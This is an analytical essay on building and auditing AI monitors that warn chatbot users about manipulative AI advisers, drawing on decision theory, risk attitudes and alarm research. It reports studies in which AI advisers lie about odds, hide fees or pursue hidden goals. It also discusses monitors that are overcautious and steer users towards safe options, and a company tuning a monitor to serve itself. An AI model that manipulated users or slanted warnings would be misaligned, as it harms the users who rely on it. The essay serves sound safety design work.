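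Buchak's reason for treating the two complaints differently is that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification. If heat has left the acquaintance in intense pain, "it might have been a muscle spasm" sounds like an irresponsible excuse. But the example is persuasive partly because the pain is intense. An investor who received 100 but could have had 200 might find "you could have got 40" an equally poor excuse, particularly if nobody had asked whether they minded the risk.

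It is also unclear whether people follow the principle in practice. A meta-analysis cited in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* found that people choosing for others are sometimes more cautious than they would be for themselves and sometimes bolder. Thoma also describes an objection from the philosopher Lisa Hecht, who argues that a gamble can be permissible when it gives somebody their only chance of a minimally decent life. If a user needs 150 to avoid eviction, for example, choosing Fund B guarantees that they will fall short.

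Buchak has since defended caution as a way of being fair to a person's possible future selves, with priority given to the unluckiest. Thoma replies that this argument seems to justify caution even towards people known to be willing to take risks, since their unlucky selves are just as badly off. According to its abstract, a conference talk by Buchak (2026) offers a single framework for taking risks on behalf of others, whether or not their attitudes to risk are known.

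### One user or ten thousand

An AI system could act on behalf of the individual user, or on behalf of the designers and regulators who control the behavior of many such systems. Users may have reason to want a different attitude to risk than designers and regulators do, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. For example, risk neutrality looks more attractive to a developer than to a single user, because the developer's system will face the same kind of choice many times.

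In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, which seems neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to choose one rule for 100 independent emergencies like this, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below half a percent, so always saving the one looks unreasonable.

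The same thing happens with the two funds.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| One user's payoff | 200 or 40, equally likely | 100 |
| Total for 10,000 users | 1.2 million, give or take about 16,000 | 1 million |
| Users who end up with 40 | about 5,000 | none |

Each payoff from Fund A is 80 above or below the average of 120, so its standard deviation is 80. If the 10,000 gambles are independent, the standard deviation of their total is 80 × √10,000, or 8,000. The expected total from Fund A is 25 standard deviations above the total from Fund B. Fund A's actual total would fall short of Fund B's only if fewer than 3,750 of the 10,000 gambles paid off, which for practical purposes never happens. A developer who cares only about the total should want everyone in Fund A.

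But no user receives the total. If the developer pooled the payoffs and shared them out equally, each user would get about 120, and even very cautious people would want to join. Without pooling, each user faces the same gamble as if the other 9,999 didn't exist. If all of them have a coefficient of 2, Fund A is worth 67 to each and Fund B is worth 100, so a developer who puts them all in Fund A goes against every user's wishes.

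The rescue case is different because anyone who might need rescuing is more likely to survive if the centre always gambles. A person is either saved or not, so even the most cautious person should want the higher chance. With the funds, the outcomes differ in size, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the chance of 200 makes up for the chance of 40.

Mogensen shows that the conflict comes from the order of the calculation. Suppose every user has the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable. If we work out what each fund is worth to each user and then add up those values, Fund A scores about 667,000 and Fund B scores 1 million. If we add up the payoffs and then apply the cautious attitude to the total, Fund A scores nearly 1.2 million, because the total is almost certain.

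Mogensen thinks that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours starting with the individual. The drawback, he points out, is that this can require us to prefer one lottery to another even though, whichever ticket comes up, both produce the same set of winnings and differ only in who gets which prize. Someone who judges policies purely by how good their outcomes are would have to be indifferent between the two. A developer can accept this drawback more easily than a government can, since each user came to the monitor for help with their own decision.

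The total matters much more when the same person receives all the payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one flip but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 a flip (the paper gives $250), and the chance of losing money over a hundred flips is only about 7%. A monitor therefore has less reason for caution about each of somebody's small weekly trades than about a single decision on their pension.

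The developer's argument also depends on the gambles being independent, and investments often aren't. If all 10,000 users buy the same Fund A, they will all get 200 or all get 40. The total will be either 2 million or 400,000, so the developer faces the same gamble as a single user, only larger.

### What do developers owe their users?

In the first of the Rethink Priorities papers, Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways a user can relate to an AI system that acts for them, as a proxy or as an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy represents the user, like an assistant that sends emails in their name, and should take the risks that the user would take. A tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or offers a few versions to choose from, much as a pension provider offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

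They lean towards treating AI systems as tools, partly because users' attitudes are hard to learn and partly because a developer should be able to refuse reckless requests. A protective monitor doesn't represent the user to anyone, so it looks more like a tool. But a pension portfolio succeeds if it makes money, whereas a monitor is supposed to protect the user's judgment. If it talks a cautious user into Fund A and the fund pays 200, the monitor has failed even though the user is richer.

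In the second paper, Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care, as manufacturers do. They say developers should test how their systems behave with different attitudes to risk, publish the results in a form ordinary people can understand, and consider refusing to offer systems with extreme attitudes, such as a financial assistant that would put someone's savings into lottery tickets.

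The paper gives no general answer on whether developers should make their systems more cautious by default. It says that a developer has to compare the harm of a loss with the harm of a missed opportunity, and that the comparison will reflect the developer's own attitude to risk. So a company that chooses caution "to be safe" is expressing a preference of its own. It may also be protecting itself, since courts are more likely to compensate people for actual losses than for gains they never had the chance to make. A user who gives up a good investment because of a monitor's warning will probably never find out that it was good, and so is unlikely to sue.

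### How well can anyone learn a user's attitude?

If the user's own attitude is the best one to use, the monitor needs a way to learn it. The third paper reviews methods for doing this and is pessimistic about the one economists use most, which is to ask people to choose between imaginary lotteries.

In a well-known version by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would take the safer lottery four times and then switch, and a cautious person would switch later. Between 56% and 81% of people were risk-averse, depending on the setup. But people took more risk when the money was imaginary, and higher stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Different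 methods also rank people's caution differently. A monitor that relied on imaginary lotteries could easily misjudge whether a user's coefficient is above or below 0.65, where the choice between the two funds switches.

Records of people's past choices are more trustworthy, but they seldom show which alternatives those people considered. Someone who holds a safe fund may have rejected a riskier one or may never have heard of it. Data about groups can supply a first guess, but it treats people as typical of their sex or age. GPT-5.2 did something like this when it recommended fewer shares to users who merely said they were women.

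In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable picture of their general attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking users to rate their willingness from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five broad groups. In their example, someone who answers 0 or 1 might want to reach the airport six hours before an international flight, while someone who answers 9 or 10 might be happy with one hour.

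This is too coarse to settle the choice between the two funds, since a user who answers 5 could reasonably want either. People's attitudes to risk also vary across parts of life. In the German survey, the correlations between areas such as driving, health and money were about 0.5, so a monitor that comments on investments should ask about investments. A user may also give a bolder answer after twenty minutes with an adviser who has been playing up Fund A's returns than they would have given at the start.

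### What changes when the user decides?

Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing about AI agents that act for people, note that a chatbot's effects come mostly through its users' decisions. The same is true of a monitor, which weakens Buchak's case for caution in particular. If the acquaintance with the sore shoulder is awake, you can explain what heat and ice might do and let him choose, so you aren't subjecting him to a risk and don't need to assume a default attitude to risk.

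A user who understands both funds and still leans towards Fund A has also given good evidence of their attitude to risk, and Buchak's own principle is to follow a known attitude. That evidence is worthless if the adviser lied about the odds. A monitor should therefore find out whether the user has been misled, which is its purpose, before it assumes anything about their attitude to risk. The cautious default would then matter mainly for users who have been misled and must decide before anyone can correct what they were told.

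Another argument for caution appeals to the feelings of whoever makes the decision. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* discusses the philosopher Luc Bovens's view that people may reasonably choose more conservatively for others than those others would for themselves, because they can't accept a terrible outcome while they are in charge. This reasoning can perhaps justify a surgeon's caution, but it is much harder to apply to a monitor, which has no share in the decision, or to its developer, who has never met the user.

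The argument from totals holds up better, because a developer who sets a monitor's instructions still influences thousands of decisions. Suppose a monitor's false alarms move 1,000 of 10,000 users from Fund A to Fund B. Together, those 1,000 users will receive about 20,000 less on average. If they are risk-neutral, the switch makes them worse off. If they all have a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the switch is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed gain of 33. The developer can calculate the change in the total without knowing anything about the users, but can't tell whether the switch is good or bad for them.

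The user's final say can also be a formality. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car had sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet the only party prosecuted was the woman supervising it. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the case to warn developers against trying to avoid liability by having users approve an AI system's plans at the last second. They argue that approval counts only if the user has had the relevant details and enough time to consider them. A user who reads "Fund B is the safer option" just before choosing has had neither, so the developer can't treat the choice as proof that the user shared the monitor's attitude to risk.

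## How can a monitor be built and tested so that it warns without deciding?

Designers first need to know whether their monitor has a preference about risk. The warden experiment could not show this, because its honest broker always argued for the fund with the highest expected value. When users moved away from that fund, the warden may have made them wary of either the risk or the broker. In a better experiment, honest brokers would recommend the safe option as often as the risky one.

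### An experiment that separates caution from distrust

Participants would choose, for real money, between Fund A (an even chance of 200 or 40) and Fund B (100 for certain). Half would talk to an honest adviser and half to a manipulative one. Each kind of adviser would recommend Fund A to half of its users and Fund B to the other half, and half of the people in each of these four groups would have a monitor. Either fund can suit a reasonable person, so an honest adviser could argue for either without misleading anyone. The manipulative adviser would lie about the odds or hide a fee, and its lies should be equally serious whichever fund it recommends.

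A few days earlier, the researchers would measure each participant's attitude to investment risk. Just before the conversation, they would ask which fund the participant leaned towards. That would show whether the monitor simply protects people's initial views, as the warden's notes suggested.

The main result would be the share of people who choose Fund A, not the share who choose "correctly". Let a be the change in that share, in percentage points, that the monitor causes when an honest adviser recommends Fund A. Let b be the change it causes when an honest adviser recommends Fund B. The researchers can then take an average and half a difference, much as Pradhan and colleagues did with their mirrored requests:

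push towards safety = −(a + b) / 2

push against the adviser = (b − a) / 2

Suppose the monitor lowers the share choosing Fund A by 14 points when the adviser recommends A, and raises it by 6 points when the adviser recommends B. Then a is −14 and b is +6, so the push towards safety is 4 points and the push against the adviser is 10. Most of this monitor's side effect is therefore distrust of the adviser. An experiment whose honest advisers recommended only Fund A would have found a 14-point move to the safe fund, making the monitor look far more risk-averse than it is.

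The researchers should also calculate these figures separately for cautious and bold participants. A 4-point push towards safety is an imposition on risk-neutral users, but may help users with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

Measuring the push towards safety to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 380 decisions in each of the four honest-adviser groups, or about 1,500 in total, if about half of participants choose each fund. The warden experiment had about 240.

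### Mirrored pairs

Designers can't run an experiment of that size every time they change a prompt. They can instead test the monitor without participants, by giving it pairs of conversations that differ in one detail and comparing how often it warns in each version.

The hard part is writing honest pitches of equal length for the two funds, because Fund A takes more words to describe. One solution is to replace Fund B with a fund that pays 110 or 90 with equal probability. The same sentences can then describe both funds, with only the numbers changed.

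The alarm rates in this table are invented to show what a designer might find after testing one monitor on three kinds of pair. d′ measures how well the monitor recognises manipulation, and c measures how high its threshold for warning is.

| Detail that changes | Honest messages flagged | Manipulative messages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends Fund A | 24% | 84% | 1.7 | −0.14 |
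| Adviser recommends Fund B | 10% | 66% | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| User says he is a man | 13% | 70% | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| User says she is a woman | 21% | 80% | 1.6 | −0.02 |
| Adviser has a man's name | 11% | 82% | 2.1 | 0.16 |
| Adviser has a woman's name | 23% | 68% | 1.2 | 0.14 |

The monitor flags 24% of honest pitches for Fund A and 10% of equally honest pitches for Fund B. It distinguishes manipulative pitches from honest ones equally well for both funds (d′ is the same), so the 14-point difference comes entirely from a lower threshold for Fund A. That difference is the monitor's risk preference, as far as we can infer one from its alarms.

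A designer can convert this difference into a judgment about how bad each error is. In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e^(d′ × c), which is about 0.8 for Fund A and 2.1 for Fund B. By the threshold rule, this monitor behaves as if a miss, relative to a false alarm, were about 2.7 times as bad when the adviser recommends Fund A as when it recommends Fund B. A risk-neutral user has no reason to want this difference if lies about either fund would cost them the same amount. A cautious user might want it, but the monitor applies it to everybody.

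The two group swaps in the table reveal different faults. When the user says she is a woman, the monitor gives more false alarms but also catches more manipulation, so it has a lower threshold for warning women. When the adviser has a woman's name, the monitor gives more false alarms and catches less manipulation, so it is worse at telling her honest messages from her manipulative ones. The designer could fix the first fault by adjusting the threshold, but that would not restore the sensitivity lost in the second.

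Part of any difference will be due to chance. The 14-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 pairs and about 5 with 400. The designer should also run the same conversations twice and test the effect of adding an irrelevant detail, such as that the user is a software engineer, because Lukassen and colleagues found that almost any added label changes some verdicts.

Alarm rates don't show what the warnings recommend. A designer can measure this by adapting the scoring method that Pradhan and colleagues used. Judges who can't see the adviser's message score each of the monitor's notes from −4 (strongly favours Fund B) to +4 (strongly favours Fund A). The average across a mirrored pair shows the monitor's own lean. If its note about the pitch for A scores −3 and its note about the pitch for B scores 0, the lean is −1.5, towards safety. Pradhan and colleagues used two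 LLM judges from different companies and randomised the order of the two positions separately for each judge. Both models could still be biased towards caution, so people should also score a sample of the notes.

### Explaining without recommending

The simplest change is to stop the monitor from recommending an option. Instead, it names the tactic and, where possible, gives a fact the user can check: "The broker said Fund A has no exit fee. The fund's fee sheet lists one." This removes the investment advice, but the monitor keeps its old warning threshold and definition of manipulation, and it still chooses which facts to mention.

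Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their watchdog this way, and its dismissable alerts changed what people chose, so a warning can have an effect without a recommendation. But a language model wrote the watchdog's reflection questions in response to each exchange, and a question can imply advice. "Are you comfortable with getting only 40?" steers a user towards Fund B almost as well as telling them to choose it. A fixed question that suits both funds, such as "What is your main reason for choosing this fund?", is less likely to do this.

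Questions may also work better than statements. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI feedback phrased as questions improved people's discernment more than causal explanations did. But requiring the watchdog's users to type a reply to each alert brought no detectable benefit, so designers have little reason to add the extra work. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that people who must explain themselves may end up rationalising the choice the chatbot promoted.

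The warden notes that best protected simulated users included a recommendation, so removing it might reduce protection. Wachowiak and colleagues say they don't yet know whether a warden influences people by its presence, its alerts or its advice. An experiment could compare four versions: a monitor that users know about but that never speaks, an alert alone, an alert with an explanation, and an alert with an explanation and a recommended action. If the third version protects people nearly as well as the fourth, designers can drop the recommendation.

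### Graded warnings

A monitor can also report how strong its evidence is, so that users with different amounts at stake can respond differently to the same warning. Engineers have studied such alarms for decades in control rooms, vehicles and security checks.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students decided whether to repair containers that an alarm system had flagged, while also doing arithmetic on another part of the screen. About 30% of the containers were faulty. Every version of the alarm had the same sensitivity (d′ of 1.7) and flagged 68 containers, but the number of warning levels varied.

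| Alarm | Level | Containers flagged | Share actually faulty | Containers users repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels of warning | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels of warning | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faults they missed did not change significantly. For a protective monitor, this would mean less harm to honest advice with no clear loss of protection.

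The levels themselves may not have caused the benefit. With three levels, people repaired most amber containers and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated the system as a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold. If so, a designer could get the same benefit by raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm. The students also had advantages that a chatbot user lacks. They practised on 100 containers, heard a sound after every mistake, and then learned how often each level was right.

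Later results are mixed. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* reports no advantage for graded alarms when researchers made it harder to check whether an alarm was right. Checking an adviser for a hidden goal is very hard, so this counts against graded warnings in a monitor. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites a driving-simulator study in which graded alerts caused fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings than single-stage alerts did, and drivers trusted them more. Those drivers were distracted, and the hazard was a braking car, which is much less ambiguous than a persuasive sentence.

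*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that the benefit of graded warnings may depend on the detector's accuracy. Students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons with help from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their performance with graded and yes-or-no advice did not differ significantly at the two lower levels. At 90%, they did worse with graded advice, and their sensitivity (d′ of 1.87) fell below that of the detector alone (2.56). They may have overruled a detector that was nearly always right because some of its messages expressed uncertainty. The experiment had only six people at each level, so it justifies testing graded warnings but not rejecting them.

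A grade is also useful only if it means what users think it means. The warden's medium-risk warnings did not meet this condition, because they were more common with honest advisers. A designer should check how often the monitor was right at each grade, separately for Fund A and Fund B.

The way a monitor handles uncertainty can reintroduce the designer's caution. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on alerts for computer-security analysts, proposes showing a calibrated probability (one that matches how often the system is right) and recommending action once it passes a threshold based on costs. It also includes a "safety override", which recommends action whenever uncertainty is high, even if the probability is below the threshold. That may suit a security team whose costs are known, but a protective monitor with the same override would warn the user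 whenever it was uncertain. If it were uncertain more often about gambles, the override would favour Fund B.

### Letting the user set the threshold

If every threshold depends on a judgment about how bad false alarms and missed warnings are, the user seems the right person to make it, and a slider from "warn me rarely" to "warn me often" would let them make it instead of the designer. The slider wouldn't correct a monitor that flags pitches for Fund A more readily than pitches for Fund B, because moving it would change the alarms for both funds and could leave the gap between them.

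Users may also set the threshold badly. Meyer and Sheridan, in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that control over a threshold helps people only if they have the relevant information and can adjust it correctly. A chatbot user doesn't know how common manipulation is or how often the monitor is wrong. Experience may not help either. In an experiment with a simulated spell-checker, 47 people edited text at different alert thresholds, and they were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold at which they made fewer errors. Chatbot users may learn even less from experience, because manipulation is much harder to notice afterwards than a spelling mistake.

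The people who most need protection may be the least likely to ask for it. In the watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's steer more often and reported less manipulation. The correlation between trust and following the steer was weak (0.22), and Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust only after the task, so the conversation may have affected that trust. They still conclude that a protective system should not depend on users to judge when they need safeguards.

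A better slider would show the consequences of each setting. For a monitor with the watchdog's sensitivity, one position could read "catches 87 of 100 manipulative messages and flags 23 of 100 honest ones", and a less sensitive position could read "catches 37 and flags about 1". Users could then weigh missed manipulation against false alarms without having to think about probabilities.

Alternatively, the designer could use information about each user to set that user's threshold. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, a hospital study, compared 15 care providers using default alarm settings with 15 using settings fitted to the patient's condition. The fitted settings produced fewer alarms, and staff responded to a larger share of them. But in a hospital, someone who understands the patient's condition can choose the setting, while a monitor would have to get the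 equivalent information from the user.

### Asking about goals first

A monitor that asks for the user's goal and attitude to risk before the adviser speaks doesn't need to assume a default. It can also explain its warnings in the user's own terms. Suppose a user has said they can't afford to end up with less than 60. If the broker recommends Fund A without mentioning its worse outcome, the monitor can write: "You said you need at least 60. Fund A pays 40 half the time, and the broker hasn't told you that." This note would be slanted if the monitor sent it to everyone, but here the monitor is applying a standard that the user chose.

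In *Position*, a paper about AI assistants, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) defend a similar rule. They want companies to offer an optional mode that serves users' long-term wellbeing and lets them choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. The assistant may push back only if it gives a reason, which it can tie to the user's stated goals, and the user can overrule it. The proposal is untested, but it gives a monitor's designer a clear limit on what the monitor may object to.

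Knowing the user's goals doesn't remove the designer's values. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a chatbot that reads a record of the user's goals, boundaries and preferences. It writes several possible replies and picks the one with the highest score:

score = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

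Manir and Oates treat "overprotection" and "protective coercion", meaning pressure through fear or guilt for the user's own good, as failures in their own right. In their tests, their chatbot scored 1.89 for coercion, compared with 2.05 for an ordinary fine-tuned version, while the autonomy scores were nearly the same (3.81 and 3.79). One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new chatbot's in 14. The design shows that a system can penalize overprotection, but the researchers chose the weights, so the same formula applies to users who would welcome some pressure and users who hate it.

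A manipulator could exploit the user's answers too. An adviser that learns a user is afraid of losses can describe a bad fund as the safe one. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a related danger by giving some manipulative advisers the user's personality scores and answers about their knowledge of programming, chatbots and investing. The information did not significantly help the advisers with people or in simulations. In the human study, however, the change in their success ranged from 19 points lower in hiring to 20 points higher in the board pitch, so a real effect is still quite possible. A statement such as "I need at least 60" is also much more useful to a dishonest broker than a score for extraversion.

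The monitor should therefore collect the answers privately and never pass them to the adviser. It should also let users revise their answers, because an honest adviser may give them a good reason to take more risk. If a user accepts that reason, a monitor that holds them to their first answer would be defending a view they have given up.

### Warning about pressure in both directions

A manipulator can frighten someone out of a good gamble or talk them into a bad one. A monitor that looks for both should flag "you'd be mad to risk ending up with 40" as readily as "you'd be mad to settle for 100". Treating them alike removes one way for a risk preference to enter the monitor's definition of manipulation.

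Existing tests give designers little help in building a monitor that recognises when someone is exaggerating a danger. In 11 of the 14 scenarios in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the manipulator wants the user to grant access, approve or buy something, or take some other bold step. The same scenarios include honest advisers, which would expose a monitor that opposes everything, but a monitor could still do well without learning to spot exaggerated dangers. The investment scenario is a partial exception, because its manipulative broker appeals to caution by playing up a fund's minimum payoff. A designer could write a reversed version of each of the other scenarios, such as one in which a colleague with a hidden motive scares a manager out of launching a good product.

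To check that a monitor treats risky and safe recommendations equally, the designer should compare how often it raises false alarms on equally honest messages of each kind, as in the mirrored pairs. The designer should not force the total number of warnings to match. If most real manipulators are selling something risky, an accurate monitor will warn more often about risky recommendations, and matching the totals would add false alarms about safe ones. A monitor with equal false alarm rates may still make users distrust every adviser.

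### Combining several models

A single model's quirks matter less if several models have to agree. Suppose three monitors each flag 20% of honest messages and make their mistakes independently. Requiring at least two votes for a warning lowers the false-alarm rate to about 10%, but if all three make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%. The voting rule also acts as a threshold. With three independent monitors, 49% of honest messages will trigger a warning if one vote is enough, and less than 1% will if all three must agree.

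Models share some mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of running an LLM judge, from a bare prompt to panels of models, on five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. A vote among the four would keep the bias, and a panel of monitors might trust an adviser more because its messages are neatly formatted. A vote could also preserve shared risk attitudes, since the six models that Sun and colleagues tested all fell close to the human average. Soumik cites earlier work in which panels of different models made judgments more reliable, and other work in which adding perspectives made some biases worse.

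Soumik also tested methods that change how a single model reaches its verdict. The most successful on ordinary questions combined a scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and a swap, in which the judge compares the same two answers again in the opposite order. If its two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. The table shows how often two of the judges matched the correct or human verdict.

| Judge and test | Bare prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Swap only | Combined method |
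|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary questions | 58.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trick questions | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary questions | 65.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o, trick questions | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |

In the trick questions, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Swapping did harm there because a judge that changed its verdict lost a correct one. The best method depended on the model, and GPT-4o gained little from any of them. These judges are more than a year old, so a designer should use the general lesson and measure the effect on a current model.

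A monitor could use a similar swap while it runs. Before warning a user who has mentioned being a woman, it would reread the conversation with that detail changed, and warn only if it reached the same verdict both times. This would block alarms that depend on the user's stated gender. It would also double the computation and, as with the trick questions, suppress some correct alarms. Deleting such details before the monitor reads the conversation would take less computation, but dialect and subject matter would still reveal them for many users.

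Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatted answers, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Methods like these can reduce a monitor's bias, but designers still need the mirrored pairs to measure what remains.

### Who checks the monitor?

The company that runs a monitor could profit from the monitor's preferences. For example, a bank might want its monitor to warn users slightly more readily about other companies' funds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that someone with bad incentives could use a monitor like theirs to steer users. They conclude that independent auditing of the monitor, as well as the adviser, should be "a baseline requirement".

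An auditor could run the mirrored pairs and publish the differences in alarm rates. The auditor should keep some of the pairs secret so that a company can't adjust its monitor to pass them. A new model or a rewritten prompt can change the threshold, so each update would need a new test. The auditor should also measure performance in real use, since the watchdog's classifier matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it but only about 80% during the experiment.

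Poonsiriwong and colleagues also argue that a monitor should run on the user's own device because it has to read every message. They cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that collected those conversations could also work out which users are easiest to influence. The watchdog doesn't yet run on the user's device. It sent conversations to the researchers' server, where they were read by a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too large for most people's devices. The researchers chose an open-weight model so that later versions could use smaller ones.

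If the monitor runs on the user's device, an auditor can't see which warnings it gives in private conversations. But if the company publishes the model and its instructions, anyone can test exactly what users have installed, and the company can't quietly change the threshold on its own server. Users could choose to send the auditor individual warnings they think were wrong. Those reports would miss manipulation that drew no warning, so the auditor would still need test conversations in which the right answer is known.
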